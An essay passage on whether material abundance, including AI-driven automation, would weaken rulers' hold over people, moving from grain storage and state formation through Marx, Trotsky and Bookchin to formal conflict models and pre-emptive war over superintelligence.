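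One test uses the exchange of crops that followed Columbus's voyages. Maize, potatoes and cassava crossed to the Old World, while wheat and rice went to the New World. This changed the advantage of cereals over roots and tubers almost everywhere, for reasons that had little to do with local rulers. In data on 151 countries between 1000 and 1950, places where cereals gained a larger advantage became more hierarchical, while places where only the land's productivity rose did not. The two groups had followed similar paths before 1500.

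However, most of this change came in the sixteenth century, and the economists themselves say that Europe and Africa hardly grew American crops until the seventeenth. Much of the early effect therefore probably comes from the Americas, where the new grains arrived with conquerors who set up their own governments. Leaving out colonies reduces the estimate by about a third, though it stays statistically significant.

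### How well does the result hold up?

Mayshar and colleagues tested many other explanations, including rainfall, irrigation, ploughs, livestock, population density and distance from trade routes, and the effect of cereals held up against most of them. An independent replication by Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023), also titled *The Origin of the State*, was less reassuring. The team reproduced the main *Atlas* results almost exactly, then changed some of the choices behind them.

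Capping the most extreme 3% of values for how much the climate favours cereals halved the main estimate and made it statistically insignificant. Among societies that farmed, Cook and colleagues found that those relying more on farming had more complex hierarchies, whether they grew grain or roots. Controlling for the type of climate further weakened the evidence for cereals, and one version of the calculation favoured productive land instead. The two effects are hard to separate, partly because land that is good for cereals is usually good in general, and the correlation between the two measures is nearly 0.8.

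The *Atlas* result is therefore less certain than the original article suggests. But Cook and colleagues did not retest the evidence on ancient states, cities or the exchange of crops, all of which supports the same conclusion. It seems fairly safe to conclude that storable grain helped states to form, though less safe to conclude that productive land made no difference at all.

More food was not enough to produce a state. New Guinea is the clearest case. People there began farming bananas, taro and yams at about the same time as the Egyptians began farming. In the seventeenth century the sweet potato arrived from America and raised both output and population. People held bigger feasts and slaughtered more pigs, but the highlands remained divided into small groups that often fought each other, and no state emerged. In Gellner's terms, the highlanders were free from the rule of kings but still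 under the power of their kin.

The economists' result also improves Gellner's theory, since it suggests that storage mattered more than surplus. It also helps explain Runciman's growers with digging sticks, who did not fit Gellner's stages. According to Mayshar and colleagues, nearly all such growers whom ethnographers have described lived on roots and tubers. They had food but no granaries, and they generally had chiefs rather than kings.

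A granary does not have to belong to a ruler, though. In the Jordan Valley, archaeologists have found a communal storage pit from about 9000 BC, before people had domesticated grain, and somebody presumably had to look after it. But at Çatalhöyük, a crowded village in what is now Turkey, families after 7500 BC kept their grain in their own houses. Stored grain gives a would-be ruler an opportunity, but people can store it in ways that limit that opportunity.

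### Nowhere else to go

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued instead that early states formed where defeated people could not leave. In Peru, mountains, desert and sea hemmed in defeated villagers, who had to stay and pay tribute. Defeated villagers in the Amazon could move and live about as well somewhere else. Mayshar and colleagues answer that the two regions also differed in their crops, with maize grown in Peru and roots in the Amazon. They add that people on small Pacific islands had nowhere to flee but did not form large states.

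More recently, David Schönholzer and Pieter François have revived the idea of escape. According to *The Origins of States*, a blog post about their paper, they find that states arose soonest in rich environments that were hard to leave, whatever the crop. This gives productive land a larger role than Mayshar and colleagues do. But it gives little support to the view that plenty dissolves power, since on this account rich land helped create states when people could not leave it. Both theories also fit Emerson's idea of dependence, since a farmer depends on a ruler when the ruler can take the grain and the farmer cannot make a living elsewhere.

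### Violence, secrets and charm

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow doubt that power has a single origin. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) they name three separate bases of domination: control of violence, control of information and personal charisma. A modern state combines them in its police, its bureaucracy and its elections, but early societies often had one without the others. The Great Sun, who ruled the Natchez people on the lower Mississippi, could have a subject killed on a whim, yet people in outlying villages largely ignored him. At Chavín de Huántar, in the Peruvian Andes, there are few signs of an army, and Graeber and Wengrow think power rested on secret religious knowledge.

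Graeber and Wengrow also distrust explanations that begin with food. Foragers in much of California stored acorns, and most of them kept no slaves, while their neighbours up the coast kept many. A defender of the storage theory can reply that acorns make poor loot because they need long grinding and soaking. Graeber and Wengrow answer that the northern raiders wanted captives more than food, and that the Californians knew about slavery and rejected it. Like the Hadza rules about meat, this suggests that people have some choice about what to do with stored food.

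Gellner would probably have accepted part of Graeber and Wengrow's argument, since his sword and book already stood for violence and knowledge. They disagree over whether farming made violence necessary. If Graeber and Wengrow are right that it did not, plentiful food would barely affect some kinds of power, such as that of a priest who keeps the only copy of a ritual.

### Did Gellner reduce power to economics?

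The sociologist Siniša Malešević (2021), in *Warfare and Group Solidarity*, calls Gellner's theory "too functionalist and economically determinist". A functionalist explains an institution by the job it does for society, and an economic determinist thinks everything else follows from economic conditions. Gellner once wrote that the washing machine, not the executioner, was the basis of industrial order. Malešević largely accepts Gellner's picture of farming societies, but objects to his expectation that production would make plunder pointless in the industrial societies that followed.

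Malešević points to the twentieth century, when violence killed between 187 and 203 million people, often with little or no economic benefit to the killers. Industrial states used industrial methods to carry out the Holocaust. He thinks coercion grew along with organisation, from the first chiefdoms to modern bureaucracies, and that prosperity gave states better ways to coerce people. People in rich countries seldom notice this coercion because their states hold a near-monopoly of force and rarely have to show it.

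Some of this criticism does not count against Gellner. He denied being a determinist, and calling violence optional is different from saying it would stop. The death toll is a total rather than a rate, and the world has many more people than it had three centuries ago. Malešević himself reports that Gellner listed conditions under which coercion could become central again, including a large technological gap between states and people caring less about wealth.

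Even so, the main criticism seems right. If rulers held back only because plunder was no longer profitable, Gellner had little to say about those who killed for a nation, a faith or an idea. He explained how control of food could produce domination, but he assumed too readily that domination would fade when that control lost its value.

### What soldiers left in the ground

During wars in the Low Countries between 1557 and 1609, Spanish armies took their food from the villages along their route. The historian William McNeill, whom Mayshar and colleagues quote, describes how villagers there began growing potatoes, which they left in the ground and dug up only as they needed them each day. Storing more wheat would not have helped the villagers, because the soldiers would have taken that too. But soldiers would not stop to dig while there was grain in the barns, so families with potatoes survived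 even the harshest requisitioning.

Mayshar and colleagues suspect that the same protection, on a larger scale, kept states weak in much of the tropics. They call productive root crops a possible "curse of plenty" because they think economic development needs a capable state, though farmers whom tax collectors could not reach may have seen these crops more favorably.

But food that nobody can seize does not always make people independent. Irish tenants lived on potatoes too, and their landlords kept power over them because they owned the land and could evict anyone who failed to pay rent. The economic historian Joel Mokyr adds that the tenants fed potatoes to pigs, which a landlord could take much more easily than a field of tubers. A bigger potato crop would not have changed either fact. The amount of a vital good, or of what people need to produce it, matters less than whether someone can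 seize or withhold it.

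## Why might abundant goods and machine labour leave rulers without a hold?

Optimists about abundance argue that if machines could make plenty for everyone, rulers would have nothing worth withholding and no need for forced labour. People have made versions of this argument since ancient Greece, though from quite different premises.

### Shuttles that weave by themselves

In *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle described a slave as a living tool. He argued that a household needs both living and lifeless tools, just as a ship's pilot needs a lookout and a rudder. He then imagined tools that could do their own work, like the moving statues of the legendary craftsman Daedalus. If shuttles wove and plectrums played the lyre with no hand to guide them, he wrote, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves".

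The argument has two premises: masters keep slaves only for their work, and tools could do all of that work. Aristotle himself gave reasons to doubt both. He said that a shuttle makes cloth, but a slave helps the master to live, more as a bed or a coat does, so a self-weaving loom would not replace a personal servant. A modern optimist can answer that household robots would do the servant's work too. Aristotle's other reason is harder to answer. He believed that some people are slaves by nature and are better off with a master. Anyone who believes this has a reason to keep slaves however good the machines become.

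Even if both premises are true, they only show what masters would want. In Emerson's terms, the machines end the master's dependence on the slave, while the slave still depends on the master for food and shelter. A master with no use for his slaves might free them, but he might also sell them or turn them out to starve.

### The cotton gin

In the 1790s Eli Whitney hoped, rather as Aristotle had, that a labour-saving machine might bring slavery to an end, according to Prologue Magazine's *Eli Whitney’s Patent for the Cotton Gin* (2004). Georgia's planters could not make money from inland cotton because its sticky seeds took so long to remove. One worker needed several hours to clean a single pound by hand, while Whitney's cotton gin could clean up to 50 pounds in a day.

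Instead, the number of enslaved people in the United States rose 71%, from 697,624 in 1790 to 1,191,362 in 1810. By 1860 it had reached 3,953,760, according to the American Social History Project's *Background Information on Slavery in the U.S.* Cotton output rose from 3,135 bales in 1790 to 731,452 in 1830, according to Macmillan's *Growth of Cotton Production in the United States, 1790–1830*. The number of slave states rose from six in 1790 to 15 in 1860, according to the National Archives' *Eli Whitney's Patent for the Cotton Gin*.

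The cotton gin saved labour in cleaning cotton, which made the labour of growing and picking it more profitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pound of cotton took one hour to grow and pick and nine hours to clean. If the gin cuts the cleaning time to almost nothing, ten hours of work yield ten pounds instead of one. Even if the price of cotton halves, a planter now earns five times as much from each hour he forces someone to work, so he wants more land and more people to work it. Picking became the slow step, and Searchable Museum's *King Cotton* describes how planters used quotas and the whip to speed it up.

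Growth in the enslaved population is weak evidence of the gin's effect, because it came mainly from births and might have happened anyway. Prices are better evidence. The number of enslaved people more than doubled between 1790 and 1820, which by itself should have made them cheaper to buy. But Macmillan's *Technology, Cotton, and Slaves* reports that their price roughly doubled between 1795 and 1805, as planters competed for field hands. Between 1790 and 1860, slaveholders moved about a million people from the coast to Alabama, Mississippi and other new cotton land. By 1850, according to Lumen Learning, 1.8 million of the country's 3.2 million enslaved people were producing cotton. The gin was not the only cause. Spinning and weaving machines, which also saved labour, raised the demand for raw cotton, and steamboats carried it to market.

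Whitney never managed to control the cotton gin. He and his partners planned to run the gins themselves and charge farmers two-fifths of the profit, payable in cotton. Farmers resented this and built their own, and a loophole in the patent law kept the partners from winning a single case until 1800. Planters could get gins elsewhere, so Whitney had little power over them. The gin was a simple machine, and the National Archives notes that enslaved labourers had supplied some of the ideas behind it. But the ease of copying it did not help the people the planters enslaved, because they had no right to own a gin, the land or the cotton, and they could not leave.

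The cotton gin did one job and left the rest to people, so its history doesn't refute Aristotle, who imagined every tool doing its own work. But it suggests that as long as production still requires some human labour, each improvement in machinery can make it more profitable to control the people who provide that labour.

### A longer working day

Karl Marx thought something similar had happened to wage workers in English mills. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), he quoted Aristotle on shuttles that weave by themselves and replied that machinery had proved "the surest means of lengthening the working-day".

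Marx's simplest reason why machines lengthened the working day was their cost. Ashworth, a cotton magnate, had remarked that a labourer who lays down his spade idles eighteen pence worth of capital, while a worker who leaves the mill idles £100,000 worth. An owner with that much money tied up wants the mill to run for as many hours as possible. Machines also put people out of work, and those people had to accept whatever hours the owners offered. Marx's third reason relied on his theory that profit comes only from living labour. Few economists now accept that theory, but the first two reasons don't depend on it.

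Yet the same chapter shows hours coming down. Parliament limited the working day under pressure from the workers, and some owners found that they lost nothing from shorter hours. In 1844 Robert Gardner cut the day from twelve hours to eleven at his two large factories in Preston. After about a year he was getting the same output for the same cost, and his workers were earning as much as before. Better machines helped make shorter hours affordable, but most mills cut hours only after workers revolted and Parliament passed a law.

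The gin and the mills both relied on people to tend or supply the machines. A factory without workers has no working day to lengthen, so neither the gin nor Marx's reply shows what would happen under AI that replaces labour.

### The queue and the policeman

Marx blamed the long hours on the people who owned the machines, but he didn't think a change of owners would be enough in a poor country. In *The German Ideology*, drafted with Friedrich Engels in the mid-1840s, he argued that communism needed an enormous increase in productive power. Without it, a revolution would only spread poverty more evenly. People would go back to fighting over necessities, and "all the old filthy business" would return.

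In *Socialism: Utopian and Scientific* (1880), Engels explained how low output leads to class rule. When nearly everyone has to work all day to keep a society alive, only a few can have time for government, law or science. For example, in a village of 110 people where it takes ten workers to feed eleven, a hundred people must work in the fields, and the other ten run the village. Engels thought that such a class would use its position, along with force and fraud, to exploit everyone else. But if each worker could feed eleven people, the villagers could each work one day in eleven, and all of them would have time for public business.

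Engels thought states existed to hold down one class on behalf of another, so he expected the state to die out once classes disappeared. In his best-known phrase, "the government of persons is replaced by the administration of things". People who quote this sometimes leave out his premise that society as a whole has taken over the means of production. Engels did not believe abundance could free anyone under private ownership, where every slump left both machines and hungry workers idle. He was not satisfied with state ownership either, because a state that took over industry could exploit its citizens as "the national capitalist".

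Engels worried too little about the concentration of ownership. In a later edition he cited the merger of 48 English alkali works into a single company in 1890. He took such mergers as a sign that public ownership was coming, since no nation would put up with such open exploitation by a few shareholders. Nations have since put up with a good deal of it. It is also hard to administer things without governing people, because a decision to move a hospital from one town to the next also decides who has to travel for care.

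The Soviet Union was a rough test of the theory. In *The Revolution Betrayed*, Leon Trotsky, a leader of the 1917 revolution exiled by Stalin, tried to explain why the Soviet state had become a dictatorship instead of dying out. In his analogy, customers can come to a shop whenever they like if it has enough goods, but must stand in line if it has few. When the lines are very long, somebody has to appoint a policeman, who then decides who gets something and who has to wait. Trotsky thought the Soviet bureaucracy's power had begun this way, much as Gellner thought the power of kings had begun at the granary.

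Earlier in the same book, in *The Dual Character of the Workers’ State*, Trotsky describes the conditions in which nobody would need the policeman. Goods would be so plentiful that people could share them as they do in a well-off family or a decent boarding house, where habit and other people's opinions provide enough control. Common ownership alone would not achieve this, because people who own factories together can still fight over what the factories produce.

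Trotsky's evidence is awkward for his theory, because Soviet output had grown a great deal by 1936 and privilege had grown with it. One reason he gave was that in the early years there had been too little for a large group to live well, whereas now there was enough to reward a minority but not to satisfy everybody. The other was that officials had interests of their own: "Nobody who has wealth to distribute ever omits himself." On this account, inequality rises as a poor country gets richer and falls only when there is enough for all. The fall was still a prediction, since the Soviet Union had provided evidence only of the rise.

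Trotsky also admitted that people's idea of "enough" keeps changing. Marx's contemporaries knew nothing of cars or radios, yet Trotsky thought a socialist society was unthinkable without them. As long as even a modest Ford was a privilege of the few, he argued, there would be a state to guard the inequality. If every new invention creates another shortage, that state may never disappear.

Scarcity may well explain how Trotsky's policeman got his post, but plenty would not necessarily remove him. If he controls the door, he can keep the queue going when the shelves are full by letting people in slowly. Trotsky partly saw this, since he wrote that the bureaucracy had outgrown its original purpose and become a power in its own right.

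### Tools of one's own

The American anarchist Murray Bookchin wanted people to be able to live without relying on shops. In his essay collection *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* (1971), he argued that modern technology could already end material want and that the existing order was artificially maintaining scarcity. He agreed with Marx that freedom needed plenty, but did not trust a workers' state to manage it.

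His argument depends on the machines' size as well as their output. He thought a community with small, versatile machine tools, computers, and solar and wind power could produce much of what it needed and understand and control its own equipment. He accepted that some industries could not shrink to that scale. By "post-scarcity" he also meant a way of life, so he would not have applied the word to people who consumed a great deal under someone else's direction.

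Bookchin's proposal improves on Engels's in one respect. Engels needed the whole of society to take over production and then run it fairly, while Bookchin's community could refuse an order from the centre because it would not starve if the centre cut it off. But the community would have to produce everything vital itself or be able to get it from several places. If a town bakes its own bread but buys all its insulin from one distant firm, that firm still has power over it. Gellner's worry about cousins also applies. A small community that supplies everything its members need has great power over any member who falls out with the rest, unless that member can go somewhere else.

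### Habitats that can leave

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks based his own argument on the ability to leave. His Culture novels describe an interstellar civilisation in which nobody lacks anything and there are almost no laws. In *A few notes on The Culture*, he explains why he thought states and corporations would lose control of people who lived in space.

To survive in space, a ship or habitat must be able to supply itself with nearly everything, and it can often move as well. An army on a planet can surround a rebellious town and wait for its food to run out, but a habitat that grows its own food and can fly away is much harder to starve out. Rulers could still destroy the habitat, since its people depend on life support, but they would then lose whatever they had hoped to get from it. Banks also thought that killing a hundred rebels usually produces two or three hundred more, and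 that the forces of repression have to win every time because a single rebel victory is enough.

Gellner noticed that nomads escaped kings for similar reasons, so the first part of this argument has some historical support. The last step is weaker. Rebels need to win only once if nobody can conquer them afterwards, but Banks says little about why nobody could. He concedes that his story could most easily have gone the other way at this point, and he assumes that the rulers had won at least once before.

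Leaving is also easier for a habitat than for a person inside it. Banks expected residents to be close-knit because they would all rely on the same machinery to stay alive, but a resident who quarrels with the others cannot step outside. In the Culture, vastly intelligent AIs called Minds run the starships and many of the habitats. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes the Minds as governing the worlds where the Culture's citizens live. Banks himself describes the status of humans aboard the ships as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". People may leave the Culture, but they lose its technology when they do.

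The Minds therefore look rather like the kind master. But Banks did imagine what a real exit would involve. When the Culture voted on whether to go to war, ships and habitats voted separately, and those in the minority declared themselves neutral and split off. They could do this because each had the means to live without the others. The example is fictional, but it shows that people would need to take such means with them for the right to leave to be worth much.

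### What AI company leaders promise

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, makes the largest promises of abundance. In September 2026 he suggested that money might "not even matter" in future (Fore, 2026, *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future*). At the White House the next day he predicted an "age of abundance" with a "universal high income", according to Gulf News' *Elon Musk*. In November he told an investment conference that people could wish for a castle and have it made as a "side project" by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts AI and Humanoid Robots Will Eliminate Scarcity* points out that he didn't explain how to distribute any of this.

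These statements describe what people would have, but not who could take it away. Musk came closer to naming a method in April, when, according to Gulf News' *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction*, he called federal payments the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. Such payments would make people less dependent on employers and more dependent on the government. They might still be an excellent idea, but the recipients' security would depend on laws and elections, which cheaper goods would not strengthen.

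The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes posts in which Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, described two ways AI could go badly wrong. Humanity could lose control of the future to AI, or a few people could use it to gain too much power. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine mal* (2026) adds that his examples of the second danger were a single country and a single laboratory. In an August interview he warned that fear of the first danger could bring about the second, because frightened people might trade away "a lot of liberty for safety".

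*Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in that interview Altman also predicted the greatest boom in small businesses that anyone has seen. Of all these statements, this comes closest to Bookchin's hope, since a person who owns a business has no boss. But if her business runs on a rented AI model, she depends instead on the provider, which can close her account. She is safer if she can switch to a rival, and safer still if she can run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on her own machines. OpenAI published two such models in 2025, but Wheatley notes that its most powerful models remain closed.

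Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that its institutions may not be mature enough to use it. According to Infobae, he told CBS in September that it had always been very strange for a private company to build this technology, and that he would accept some form of joint governance by democratic governments. Both he and Altman expect AI to bring great benefits, but in these statements neither relies on those benefits to keep power in check. Each also runs a company that would be among the first to have too much power.

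OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an autumn 2026 essay written in a personal capacity, contrasts most clearly with Musk. It describes a hypothetical company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and run the factories with almost no human labour. If such companies took over the economy, people might live very well on what the machines produced, provided the machines held them in high regard, or a few people might hold extraordinary power over everyone else. The same technology could lead to either result, so we cannot predict which to expect from a forecast of how much it will produce.

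Suppose a family has a machine that makes all its food, clothes and medicine. If the machine runs on the family's own solar panels and can make its own spare parts, nobody can rule them by threatening to withhold these things, though armed men could still drive them out of the house. The optimists are right about this family, and about a family that could take its machine and settle elsewhere. If the machine instead needs a new licence from its only manufacturer every morning, the family eats just as well, but the manufacturer can stop the meals whenever it likes, as the owner of the village's one deep well could stop the water.

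## Would abundance make seizing power less worthwhile?

A manufacturer that can stop a family's meals any morning may have no wish to do so if its owners already have everything they want, because starving a customer would gain them nothing. The same might be true of a general or a company head who could seize a country but already lives as well as anyone can. Such people would still dominate others, since they would keep the power to harm them, but everyone else would be much safer.

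### A thousand times as much

The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks abundance could remove much of the motive for conflict. He argued this in a 2018 talk in London and again in a 2024 essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*.

Suppose two parties each hold 0.5 of a total of 1. If the total never changes, one party can gain only what the other loses. If the total grows to 1.5 and one party takes 90% of it, the other is left with 0.15, less than a third of what it had before. Both parties have good reason to fight over the division. But if the total grows a thousandfold and one party takes 90%, the other still gets 100, which is 200 times what it started with. Drexler imagines such a world, in which billionaires build starships and even the poorest people have orbital spacecraft.

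He also assumes that each extra unit of wealth matters less than the one before. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, which measures how much someone values their wealth and counts every doubling the same. Having 90% instead of half then adds 0.59, however large the total is. Receiving half of the growth adds 0.41 if the total grows by half, and 6.91 if it grows a thousandfold. Seizing the larger share therefore more than doubles a party's gain in the first case, but increases it by less than a tenth in the second.

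Grabbing is also dangerous because other people resist it. Drexler concludes that a party facing thousandfold growth should aim for a division that looks reasonably fair to everyone, because grabbing more would risk an enormous gain for a small addition. He expects fighting over resources in the South China Sea would come to look absurd. But he thinks this change would require leaders to understand what was coming before they made their decisions. He also says competition for resources is only one cause of conflict.

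### How sure would a bidder have to be?

Drexler gives no figures for the risk, but his assumptions are enough to work some out. Let the total grow by a factor G. A party can accept an equal split, which gives it 0.5G, or bid for 90%, which gives it 0.9G if the bid succeeds. Suppose that a failed bid leaves it with the 0.5 it has today, so that it misses all of the growth. If p is the chance of success, the bid and the equal split are equally attractive when

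p × ln(0.9G) + (1 − p) × ln(0.5) = ln(0.5G)

Subtracting ln(0.5) from both sides and rearranging gives

p = ln(G) / ln(1.8G)

With growth of 1.5 times, p is 0.405 divided by 0.993, or 41%, so a party with an even chance of winning should try to seize power. With thousandfold growth, p is 6.91 divided by 7.50, or 92%, so only a party nearly certain of winning should try. This rise in p illustrates Drexler's argument and seems to support it strongly.

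However, it depends heavily on what happens to the loser. Suppose that a failed bidder ends up with the other 10% of the enlarged total. The condition becomes

p × ln(0.9G) + (1 − p) × ln(0.1G) = ln(0.5G)

Now G appears in every term and cancels, leaving p = ln(5) / ln(9), or 73%, whatever the value of G. Under logarithmic utility, growth discourages the bid only because a failed bidder loses the growth. That could well happen, since a war might destroy the machines or a court might imprison a defeated plotter, but it is an assumption that abundance doesn't guarantee.

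The result changes again if people can have enough. Take the utility function u = c / (c + 1), where c is what a person has. It rises quickly at first and then flattens, getting ever closer to 1 without reaching it. If the total grows to 1.5, an equal split scores 0.429, a successful bid scores 0.574 and a failed bid that leaves 10% scores 0.130. The chance of success needed is

p = (0.429 − 0.130) / (0.574 − 0.130) = 67%

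With thousandfold growth, the three scores are 0.9980, 0.9989 and 0.9901, and the chance of winning needed to justify the bid rises to 90%. Here growth discourages the bid even though the loser keeps a share, because losing would reduce satisfaction by more than winning would increase it. Someone who values every unit equally needs a 50% chance at either scale.

| How the bidder values wealth | What a failed bidder has | Chance needed, 1.5-fold growth | Chance needed, 1000-fold growth |
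|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling counts the same | Today's 0.5 | 41% | 92% |
| Every doubling counts the same | 10% of the new total | 73% | 73% |
| Can have nearly enough | 10% of the new total | 67% | 90% |
| Every unit counts the same | 10% of the new total | 50% | 50% |

Drexler himself doubts that logarithmic utility describes people well over such large changes. In a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he imagines someone who receives $100,000 a year and could either double it or choose between $100 million and $200 million. Logarithmic utility gives both doublings the same value, but most people would care far more about the first. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on a person's circumstances when choosing, and that his argument works only if leaders face something like a single decision about the whole expansion.

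That condition is hard to meet. At about 3.5% a year, which Drexler cites as the usual rate of world growth, a thousandfold increase would take some 200 years, so nobody would base a decision on the whole increase. Even very fast growth might come in stages. Seventeen rounds of 50% growth multiply the total by about a thousand, and a party that looks only one round ahead needs a 41% chance of success in each round for seizing power to be worthwhile.

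Assuming only two parties also makes the fair share larger than it would be among many people. If a million people hold equal shares and one of them tries to seize 90% of everything, the first formula gives the chance of success needed to make the attempt worthwhile as about 3% when the total grows by half and 34% when it grows a thousandfold. Growth still discourages the attempt, but an ambitious person might accept a one-in-three chance.

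### Half of everything for fighting

The discussion so far has treated the chance of winning as fixed, but rivals can improve their chances by arming. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer wrote that people can make a living by producing things or by taking what others produce. He asked whether greater wealth and better opportunities to produce lead people to settle peacefully.

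His basic contest model gives a discouraging answer. In the version that Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, set out, two equal rivals each have resources R, such as hours of work, and no authority stands above them. Each rival spends F on fighting and the rest on production. An hour of production yields A units of output, so their combined output is A(2R − F₁ − F₂). They then divide it in proportion to their fighting effort, and the first rival receives

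F₁ / (F₁ + F₂) × A(2R − F₁ − F₂)

One more hour of fighting wins the first rival a larger share of the output but leaves less output to share. It should keep adding hours until the gain equals the loss:

F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)² × A(2R − F₁ − F₂) = A × F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

A cancels from both sides. Since the rivals are equal, both choose the same F, and the condition simplifies to R − F = F, so each spends half of its resources on fighting.

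If each rival has 100 hours and an hour of work makes one unit, each spends 50 hours fighting and ends up with 50 units. If machines raise output to 1,000 units an hour, both become a thousand times richer but still spend 50 hours each fighting, because the machines raise the value of an hour of work and the value of what an hour of fighting can capture by the same factor. Improving both sides' weapons equally doesn't change the result either, because only the ratio of their fighting efforts matters.

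Diminishing returns to wealth don't reduce fighting in this model. Fighting determines each side's share rather than the odds of winning everything, so anyone who prefers more to less chooses the same 50 hours, even someone who is nearly satisfied.

The model also allows for unequal rivals. Hirshleifer (1991) argues in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders often improve their position because they have more reason to fight. If one rival has 120 hours and the other 80, each still spends 50 fighting, so the poorer side uses a much larger share of its time and the two end up with equal incomes. Hirshleifer's fuller version allows the rivals' work to be more productive when combined. In Heley's (2022) step-by-step reworking of that version, also titled *The Paradox of Power*, the productivity term drops out in the same way.

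People in rich countries don't spend half their time fighting their neighbours. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, explain that legal protection, capable states and social norms can greatly reduce the cost of conflict. They still find a large cost in rich countries, where much of the conflict consists of lawsuits and lobbying. The contest model is a poor description of neighbours who can call the police, but a better one of rival states or of factions trying to take over the police.

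It also gives people only two uses for their time, though someone with plenty might prefer to rest. Bates, Greif and Singh (2002), in *Organizing Violence*, add leisure to a model of a society without a state. They conclude that people in such a society may have to stay poor to have peace, and put up with violence if they want to prosper. In thirteenth-century England, where the crown was too weak to keep order, demand for wool made grazing land more valuable, and magnates hired armed followers to defend and extend their estates. Among the Kikuyu of twentieth-century Kenya, coffee and the growth of Nairobi raised the value of land. Families sued one another over it, and some later killed for it. During the Mau Mau rebellion that followed, the rebels killed 32 white colonists and more than 2,000 Kikuyu.

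In both cases people fought over land, which nobody could make more of, so neither shows what happens when goods in general become cheap. They do show that people can grow richer and more violent at the same time. *The economics of violence in natural states* (van Besouw, Ansink and van Bavel, 2016) reaches a similar result with a model in which armed leaders can either join a ruling coalition that taxes production or plunder as warlords. In the model's more productive societies, the coalition taxes away a smaller share of production and more of the leaders become warlords.

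Automation might make the incentive to fight even stronger. In Hirshleifer's model, an hour spent fighting is an hour not spent working, so fighting reduces the prize. If machines do the work, the prize stays the same size however long people fight over it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give a simpler model of that situation, in which two equal rivals each spend a quarter of the prize on arms. Each would spend 25 to fight over 100 and 25,000 to fight over 100,000. With the larger prize, both would be better off but far more heavily armed.

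Making fighting less decisive reduces the share of resources devoted to it in these models, whereas raising output does not. Garfinkel and Skaperdas use a number, m, for how strongly an advantage in arms affects the outcome, and each side in the production model devotes m / (m + 1) of its resources to fighting. That share is a half when m is 1, as above, and a third when m is 0.5. This supports a different part of Drexler's argument, his hope that purely defensive systems could let countries protect themselves without threatening one another, because better defences would reduce the reward for arming.

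### Fear of a stronger rival

War is destructive and its outcome is uncertain, so two cautious rivals should prefer to divide the prize according to their strength instead of fighting. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that they can still end up as heavily armed as if they were going to fight, because each needs weapons to bargain for its share. Even if Drexler is right that abundance makes war pointless, everyone could still live under threat.

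A bargain can also fail because neither side can rely on the other to keep it, even though both prefer it to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon calls this a commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can convincingly promise not to.

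The problem is worse when one side is growing stronger. It may sincerely offer a fair division now, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and the other side will have to agree. Fearon argues that a declining state may attack because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect the other state to attack. Before the First World War, Russia might have liked to promise Austria-Hungary that it would not exploit its growing strength in the Balkans, but Fearon says such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth making. He thinks this kind of fear usually leads to war only in combination with other causes.

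Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* that large, rapid shifts in power can cause conflict in this way even if both sides know everything about each other. The mechanism applies to coups and civil wars as well as wars between states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that war destroys a fifth of everything and that a party has a 50% chance of winning today but expects only a 20% chance next year. If it fights now, it can expect 50% of the remaining 80%, or 40% of the original total. If it waits, its rival will have an 80% chance of winning and could expect 64% from a war, so the rival will demand at least that much. That would leave the declining party with at most 36%, so it does better on average to fight now.

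Both figures are shares of the total, and making the total a thousand times larger doesn't change which is greater. In Powell's formula for patient parties, fighting is worthwhile when

Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is the expected fall in the chance of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys. The size of what they are fighting over doesn't appear.

A defender of Drexler could reasonably reply that Powell's parties care only about their average payoff, whereas a party for which 360 out of 1,000 is nearly enough would much rather keep that for certain than toss a coin for 800 or nothing. But the 360 is certain only while the party can still inflict losses on its rival in a war. If the party had no chance of winning and the rival could defeat it without losses, the rival could take everything. The party would then depend on the rival's goodwill for whatever it received, however rich the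 world was.

A party might also fight to avoid arming forever. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's two-period model, a war in the first period eliminates the loser, so the winner needs no weapons in the second. If the rivals care about both periods equally and m is 1, war is worthwhile for both whenever it destroys less than a fifth of the resources. This threshold again doesn't depend on the amount of resources. Caring more about the future makes war more attractive, since the winner enjoys the savings for longer.

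Fear of a rival also lowers the chance of success a party needs before bidding for 90% is worthwhile. Suppose that a party that holds back faces a chance q that its rival will seize power, leaving it as badly off as if its own bid had failed. The chance of success it needs is then the earlier figure multiplied by (1 − q). With thousandfold growth and q at one half, the needed chance falls from 92% to 46%, so a bid with even odds becomes worthwhile. Abundance still helps, because with 1.5-fold growth a bid with even odds was worthwhile even without fear. But each party knows that the other is making the same calculation, so both have more to fear.

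The technology that could bring thousandfold growth could also shift power very quickly to whoever has it first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war. A state that expected to lose the race should welcome a fair share of the proceeds, but it would have very little reason to believe it would get one.

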